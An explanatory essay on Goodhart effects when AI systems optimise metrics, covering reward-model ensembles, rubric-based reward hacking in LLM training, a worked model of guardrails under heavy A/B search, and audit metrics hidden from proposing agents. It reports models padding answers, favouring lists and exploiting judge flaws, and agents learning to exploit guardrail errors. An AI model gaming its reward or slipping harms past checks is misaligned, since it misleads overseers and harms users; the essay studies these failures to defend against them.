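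One of their tests resembles a search through product variants. A language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the researchers picked the answer with the highest score. When they averaged the scores of the five reward models trained on the noisy data, picking from more answers eventually made the chosen answer worse by the gold standard. The decline did not occur when they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. Combining the models improved the final result by up to about 75 percent over the average for a single reward model.

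In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, so Coste and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

The five reward models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting conditions and the order of the data. Combining them helps when their mistakes differ. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found more serious limits using real human preferences. The researchers trained five reward models from scratch to make them more varied. In a summarisation test, a combination of these beat the starting model 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for models that shared their early training and 85.3 percent for a single one.

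But some faults got high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. About 8 percent of the replies in the human preference data were lists, but after training, about 50 percent of the model's replies were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models scored general quality. When they scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

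A standard formula explains why adding more measures may do little good. If k measures have errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

If the measures' errors are independent, averaging five measures reduces the error to 45 percent of its original size, and averaging 100 reduces it to 10 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 77 percent remains with five measures and 71 percent with 100. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models used in training grows, the trained model approaches the one that best satisfies their average, which includes any bias they all share.

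Engagement metrics can share errors in the same way, as they did when OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did better on every user measure. Adding another engagement metric would then help little, just as a sixth reward model would help little if it also gave lists higher scores. A guardrail metric with different errors would help more, even if it were less accurate on its own.

### Checklists with dozens of criteria

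By 2026, developers were also training models with rubrics, which are checklists written for each question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This reward is much like a weighted OEC with dozens of components.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions, each marked against an average of about 26 criteria. They had three stronger models mark the same answers, to distinguish mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a judge can keep crediting a criterion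 even after researchers delete the text that met it.

Training with the better judge did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare medical answers from before and after this training. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they were not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

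The rubrics may have encouraged this, because 90.2 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 8.6 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights to test whether the rubrics had this effect.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the fault lies in adding up the criteria. Suppose, as an invented example, that a medical answer is scored on five equally weighted criteria, one requiring an urgent referral and four minor ones. An answer that gives the referral and meets the first two minor criteria scores 60 percent, while one that omits the referral but meets all four minor criteria scores 80 percent. If the referral and the first two minor criteria are grouped to earn credit only when all three are met,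 the first answer still scores 60 percent but the second drops to 40 percent.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on medical questions with several kinds of reward. In the table, coverage is the model's score on the kind of criteria it was trained to meet. Appropriateness is its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

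| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the model was trained on the sum of the criteria, coverage rose and appropriateness fell by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. In the last row, each group also had a failure clause, which cancelled all the group's credit if the response did something such as delay urgent care.

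This is the closest test so far of Kuaishou's exchange score against Spotify's rule that every guardrail must pass. It only partly favours Spotify's approach. A single judgement of the whole checklist did as well as the strict groups, so the benefit may come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Every version trained on the checklist still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Training still added together the credit from different groups, and the models continued to pad their answers.

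The damage also depended on the subject. When the criteria were added together, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers could not fully explain this improvement.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that a model could not rely on the same easy ones every time. On science questions, the average score from a stronger judge late in training was 50.4 percent with the full rubric and 57.4 percent when they dropped half the criteria. On medical questions, the gain was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1 percent.

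Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. With the full rubric, the science score had peaked at 67.5 percent before falling, so stopping near the peak would have helped more. But the training judge's score was still rising at that point, and the decline appeared only in the stronger judge's scores, which cost 20 times as much to obtain. A company would similarly need an occasional expensive check to know when to stop. Randomly dropping guardrail metrics would be unsafe, because the company might test a harmful variant while the relevant guardrail was switched off.

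### From training runs to product launches

Training puts far more pressure on a score than a programme of A/B tests does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each full training run used the judge's scores on about 150,000 answers to update the model 300 times. By comparison, Kuaishou's AgentX tested 100 variants in three weeks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that under strong optimisation a model can come to exploit small flaws in a proxy systematically. A company's products are therefore unlikely to deteriorate as fast as these models did.

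Coste and colleagues' test of picking the best answer is a better guide, because it involved selection without training. They measured the pressure of choosing the best of n answers as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 3.6 for the best of 100, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 8.4 for the best of 12,500. On this scale, a search through 1,000 variants applies about 70 percent of the greatest pressure in the test. The comparison is rough, because the test involved choosing a new answer for every question, while a company usually launches one variant for everybody. But a system that builds each round of variants on the last round's winners keeps adding pressure, and over many rounds the process becomes more like training.

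In product tests, real people can leave, complain or return what they bought. The experiments on language models can measure quality quickly, but the measure usually comes from another model, and such measures can conflict badly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared science answers without a rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer about 1 percent of the time and the other about 90 percent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study that used a gold reward model, also warns that this method leaves out any gap between the ratings people give and what they want. A company has that gap if its users give high ratings to things they later regret.

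The most practical idea for companies may be a check that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran before any training. It edited 300 medical answers in ways that should have made them worse and recorded how the reward changed. When the criteria were added up, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both edits would score higher than the original. With groups and failure clauses, the same two edits changed the reward by +2.2 and −2.2 points, so making both no longer raised the score.

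A company could test its metric portfolio in a similar way before letting agents search against it. It could make a feed slightly more repetitive or a chatbot slightly more flattering, show the change briefly to a small group of users, and see whether it would pass the portfolio's launch criteria. Unlike Bing's labelled experiments, these deliberately worse variants would let the company look for gaps in advance, though it could test only for kinds of harm that somebody had thought of.

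## A worked model of guardrails under heavy search

Testing a metric portfolio with deliberately worse variants can reveal a gap in it, but doesn't show how much harm a search through thousands of variants would do. A simple mathematical model gives some idea of that harm and of how good a guardrail would have to be to prevent it.

### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one requires decreasing another. A machine receives a proxy goal that depends on only some of the attributes, and it improves that goal as far as resources allow.

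The example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8, so that true value is 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true value rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

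Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. They also prove that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

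Some of these assumptions fit a company with guardrails. No portfolio records everything that users value, and screen space and users' attention are limited. The argument still applies when the company adds a guardrail, because that stops only one more attribute from falling, and the search can still sacrifice any attribute that the portfolio omits.

Other assumptions fit less well. The machine optimizes a fixed proxy without end, whereas a company tests a finite number of variants and revises its metrics. Many products can also improve in every respect at once, for example when a bug is fixed. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper, but its meta-review mentions reviewers' doubts about how far the results apply to real settings. The theorems describe where an unlimited search ends up, so predicting what happens after 100 or 10,000 variants requires further assumptions about what typical variants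 do.

### An illustrative model

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Each variant changes the OEC by M and unmeasured quality by U, in the same units of value, so its true value is M + U. M and U are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 respectively and a correlation of −0.5.

A variant that raises the OEC by one unit then lowers unmeasured quality by 1.5 units on average (0.5 × 3), so

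E[M + U | M] = M − 1.5M = −0.5M

The best of 100 variants raises the OEC by about 2.5 and has an expected true value of about −1.3. The best of 10,000 raises the OEC by about 3.9 and has an expected true value of about −1.9. The company does more harm by testing more variants, even though it measures M perfectly.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a general formula that gives the same slope of −0.5 for these numbers. It also proves that with normal distributions, pushing up a metric raises the goal if the goal has a higher variance than the gap between goal and metric. In this model the goal, M + U, has a variance of 7 and the gap has a variance of 9, so the guarantee does not apply.

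The result depends on both invented numbers for U, the correlation and the standard deviation. If the correlation were −0.3, each unit gained in M would lower U by only 0.9 units, and more search would help even without a guardrail. More search would also help if the correlation stayed at −0.5 but U had a standard deviation of 1.

Evidence for a negative correlation is mixed. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) describes the usual argument that customers who click more also buy more, but a clickbait headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. Metrics that rise together across customers may therefore move in opposite directions when a company changes its product. Provenzano, who works at the online fashion retailer Zalando, then compared 69 candidate proxies with short-term profit in 262 experiments and estimated a positive relationship for every proxy. However, profit over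 a few weeks is very different from unmeasured quality, and these were ordinary experiments rather than the winners of a large search.

### How good the guardrail has to be

Now suppose the company adds a guardrail metric that reflects U imperfectly:

G = U + noise

where the noise has variance s and is unrelated to M and U. A variant passes if G is at least −1, so the company accepts a measured loss of up to one unit.

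Among variants with the same M, U has a mean of −1.5M and a variance of 9 × (1 − 0.5²) = 6.75. G has the same mean but a variance of 6.75 + s. An analyst who knows both M and G should therefore estimate U as

E[U | M, G] = −1.5M + [6.75 / (6.75 + s)] × (G + 1.5M)

The second term corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference between the guardrail result and the result predicted from M alone. That fraction is smaller when the guardrail is noisier.

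When M is very high, most variants fail the guardrail and those that pass do so narrowly, so G stays close to −1 however high M goes. With G fixed, each extra unit of M changes the expected value of U by

−1.5 + 1.5 × 6.75 / (6.75 + s) = −1.5s / (s + 6.75)

The extra unit of M is itself worth 1, so further search breaks even when 1.5s = s + 6.75, or s = 13.5. The correlation between the guardrail and unmeasured quality is then

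3 / √(9 + 13.5) ≈ 0.63

Further search eventually helps when the correlation is higher, but keeps doing harm when it is lower. The table shows the expected true value across all variants that pass, including those that pass comfortably.

| Gain in the OEC (M) | No guardrail | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.63 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
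| 3 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

Any of these guardrails is better than none, but with the weakest, the company would do better to launch nothing than to launch a passing variant with an M of 2 or more. At a correlation of 0.63, value still falls slightly as M rises, because the break-even formula holds only at extreme values of M. The break-even correlation is about 0.73 for variants with an M of 2 and about 0.69 for those with an M of 4.

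The threshold also rises if more is at stake outside the portfolio. If U had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 3, the break-even correlation for extreme values of M would be 0.85.

Real metrics can fall well short of this. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to estimate the correlation between measured effects on three short-term metrics and true effects on a long-term outcome. The correlations were 0.03, 0.17 and 0.26, and the best weighted combination of the metrics reached 0.30. These metrics were proxies for a long-term goal rather than guardrails, so the comparison is loose. In the model, a guardrail with a correlation of 0.3 removes only about a fifth of the harm from each further unit of M.

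A company may also struggle to tell which side of the threshold it is on. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that for many metrics, random errors in the metric had a correlation of about 0.6 with random errors in the long-term outcome, because both were measured on the same users. A raw correlation of 0.6 between two metrics across past experiments could therefore be mostly chance. Analysts can correct for shared errors, but they still need a good measure of the goal. In Provenzano's archive, a typical experiment had 2.25 million customers in each group, yet only an estimated 10 percent or so of the variation in measured profit effects was real, and the uncertainty range for that estimate included zero.

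### Rare variants with very large effects

Very large effects are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but product experiments sometimes produce them. A search bug at Bing, for example, raised revenue by more than 30 percent.

Suppose one variant in 1,000 exploits a flaw that raises the OEC by 8 and does serious damage that no guardrail covers. The chance that a search includes such an exploit is 9.5 percent with 100 variants and 63 percent with 1,000, and it is almost certain with 10,000. If the search includes an exploit, it will select it, since the best of 10,000 ordinary variants gains only about 3.9. Past experiments would give little warning, because an archive of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no exploit, in which case any correlation estimated from it would describe only ordinary variants.

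*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between a measure and a goal changes as selection gets stricter. If the gap between them is normally distributed and unrelated to the goal, the correlation weakens very slowly. If the gap has a much thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. As a rough guide for thick tails, the paper suggests that with an overall correlation of 0.99, being more selective than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

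One defence is to cap the credit a variant can receive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which studies the training of language models, finds that a bounded reward can prevent failures caused by thick-tailed errors. Suppose the company counts any OEC gain above 2 as 2 and picks at random among the variants that reach the cap. Out of 10,000 variants, about 227 ordinary ones and 10 exploits would reach it, so the chance of picking an exploit would fall from nearly 100 percent to about 4 percent.

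A cap may lead the company to pass over a real breakthrough. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best way to run experiments depends on whether most gains come from typical ideas or from rare big successes. An abstract of that work, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, reports "extremely fat tails" at Bing, which favours testing many ideas on fewer users each. But smaller tests are less able to detect the harm that guardrails are meant to catch. A fat tail on a metric could also contain both breakthroughs and exploits, and the company cannot distinguish them using that metric alone.

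### Volume, selection and learning

AI systems can make the problem worse by proposing more variants, selecting more strictly among them, or learning from the variants that passed. These call for different remedies.

To isolate the effect of volume, suppose 10,000 proposals have already won on the OEC and the company launches every one that passes its guardrails. Of the 10,000, 500 (5 percent) damage a guardrail metric and 100 (1 percent) damage only unmeasured quality. If the guardrails have 95 percent power to detect the damage they cover, they let through 25 of the 500 and all of the 100. Four in five of the 125 harmful launches therefore involve damage that no guardrail could detect.

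With only 100 proposals, the same rates would give one launch with unmeasured damage and a one-in-four chance of another harmful launch. Testing more proposals therefore doesn't make the average launch worse, and it produces more good changes. But small undetected losses add up faster, perhaps before people notice them.

Selection adds two problems to the harm that comes with a high M in the model. Choosing the top scorer favours lucky measurements, which is the optimizer's curse described earlier, and luck can affect the guardrail as well as the OEC. Spotify can leave the significance level of its guardrail tests unchanged because each experiment decides on a single change. But if 1,000 variants each worsen a guardrail metric by the full margin and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about 50 will pass, and a company that chooses the one with the highest OEC will launch a harmful change.

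*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) tested this with a simulation based on 3.1 million ride-hailing trips in New York. A company wants to increase trips by paying drivers to work in certain zones, but must not reduce service too much in the zones where riders already wait longest. In one scenario, service losses fell only on those zones. The company considered only plans whose estimated loss was acceptable and picked the one with the largest estimated gain in trips, but the actual loss still exceeded the limit in 16 percent of selections.

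The paper's own method uses half the data to generate plans and the other half to judge them. It accepts a plan only if a cautious estimate, calculated to hold for all the plans at once, stays within the limit. The selected plan broke the limit in 2 of 3,571 selections, or 0.06 percent, but in about a quarter of the simulations the method approved no plan. The protection can also fail if analysts overlook some of the ways payments in one zone affect another.

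Suppose an agent learns from the 10,000 proposals by basing its next batch on those that passed, copying each equally often. So far this makes the agent safer, because the share of proposals that damages a guardrail metric falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, while the share that damages only unmeasured quality stays at about 1 percent.

But suppose changes that damage only unmeasured quality raise the OEC twice as much as harmless ones, and the agent copies proposals in proportion to their gains. The ratio of damaging to harmless proposals then doubles each round. Damaging changes make up about a quarter of proposals after five rounds and more than half after seven. A record of failed tests, such as the one *AgentX* describes, would not include them.

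An agent can also learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. With the 0.63 guardrail in the model, a variant that passes with an M of 3 has a guardrail result about 4 units better than its real effect on U. Some of this gap is luck that will disappear in a new test. The rest comes from a lasting difference between what the guardrail measures and what users value, and an agent can build on that difference in the next round.

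A test can become misleading when it is used repeatedly. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models propose rewrites of their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final results.

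### More power or a new guardrail

The table applies three possible remedies to the 10,000 proposals. It ignores harmless changes that the guardrails block by mistake.

| Remedy | Launches that damage a guardrail metric | Launches that damage only unmeasured quality | Harmless launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100 | 9,400 |
| Raise power to 99% | 5 | 100 | 9,400 |
| Add a guardrail that covers half the unmeasured damage | 25 | 52.5 | 9,400 |
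| Test one tenth as many proposals | 2.5 | 10 | 940 |

More power reduces only the smaller source of harm. In the normal model it does more, because part of the guardrail's noise comes from testing on a limited number of users. Tripuraneni and colleagues express the relationship as

correlation of the measured metric = true correlation / √(1 + v)

where v is the variance from sampling users divided by the variance of the metric's true effects. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and v is 1. The measured metric then has a correlation of 0.57, below the break-even. Doubling the number of users halves v and raises the correlation to 0.65. But if the true correlation is only 0.5, even an unlimited number of users could not bring it to 0.63.

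A company can't always solve this by choosing a more sensitive metric. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) finds that proxies that respond more readily in short tests tend to be worse at detecting movements in the long-term goal. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore vary the weights with the size of the test. Small tests rely more on less noisy metrics, while large ones can use noisier metrics that follow the goal more closely. Alcain and colleagues suggest that a central board set the limits for their expected-loss measure. The measure encourages larger tests, but it doesn't help with harm that the metric misses.

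A new guardrail is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the old one. Suppose two guardrails each have a noise variance of 27 and a correlation of 0.5 with U, so neither reaches the break-even alone. If their errors are independent, using both has the same effect on the slope as halving the noise variance to 13.5, which is exactly the break-even. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, no finite number of such guardrails will reach it. Reward models that all favoured lists had the same problem of shared errors. The company also has to know roughly what its existing measures miss before it can design a guardrail to catch it, and the new guardrail becomes another target once the agents receive its results.

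### A metric the proposer never sees

An audit metric is a measure of quality that the company never uses to choose variants and never shows to the system that proposes them. Even if it is too noisy to judge a single launch, it can show that the whole programme is doing harm.

Suppose the company uses the weak guardrail with a correlation of 0.3 and keeps launching variants with an M of 3. The average launch lowers unmeasured quality by 3.8 units. An equally weak audit metric with independent errors has a standard error of about 10 for any one launch, which is too large to detect the loss. When the company averages the audit metric over 100 launches, the standard error falls to about 1, and the loss is nearly four times as large. The company can then detect the average loss, which the guardrail missed in all 100 launches, but it can't identify the worst launches.

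Keeping the metric secret matters more than testing on new users. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 questions that the models had never used for selection removed the average exaggeration of their progress, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that choosing a winner on one part of the data and estimating its effect on another nearly eliminates selection bias, but leaves a smaller sample for each step. Both methods correct only for luck, so an audit metric must also measure something the original metric does not.

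The audit also loses its value if its results guide later proposals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes how analysts who keep consulting the same reserved data can end up fitting their conclusions to it. The paper gives a method for safely consulting the data many times, but it protects against chance patterns in the data, not against a flawed measure. A company could limit the problem by withholding audit results from the agents and using the results only to decide whether people should pause the search and revise the portfolio. The revised portfolio would still reflect what the audit found, so the company would need to replace the audit metric from time to time.

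### Fewer trials

Testing a tenth as many proposals cuts both harmful and harmless launches by nine tenths. Judged by volume alone, a limit on testing is worthwhile only if the damage from the bad launches outweighs the gains from the good ones, or if the company needs time to discover the damage.

Limiting how many variants compete for each launch works differently, because it reduces selection pressure. Whether it helps depends on the guardrail. In the earlier table, cutting M from 4 to 2 raises expected true value from −1.2 to −0.4 with the weak guardrail, but lowers it from 2.7 to 1.9 with the strong one, so a company with a strong guardrail would give up real improvements. The case for a limit is stronger when exploits are rare, since a search through 100 variants will usually contain none.

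For a system that learns, the number of rounds between reviews matters most. If harmful proposals double relative to harmless ones each round, they would make up about 8 percent of proposals at a review after three rounds, but a majority at a review after seven. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for their machine. People can keep raising true value by regularly changing the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates. In practice, people would have to notice which omitted attribute had become important, which an audit metric could help them do.

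The company should also enforce these limits in conventional code. Meta's ABTest Agent loads many of its instructions only when they seem relevant, and Daley and colleagues point out that if the agent never loads an instruction, it won't follow it, and no error message will appear. A limit on trials that exists only in a prompt could fail the same way.
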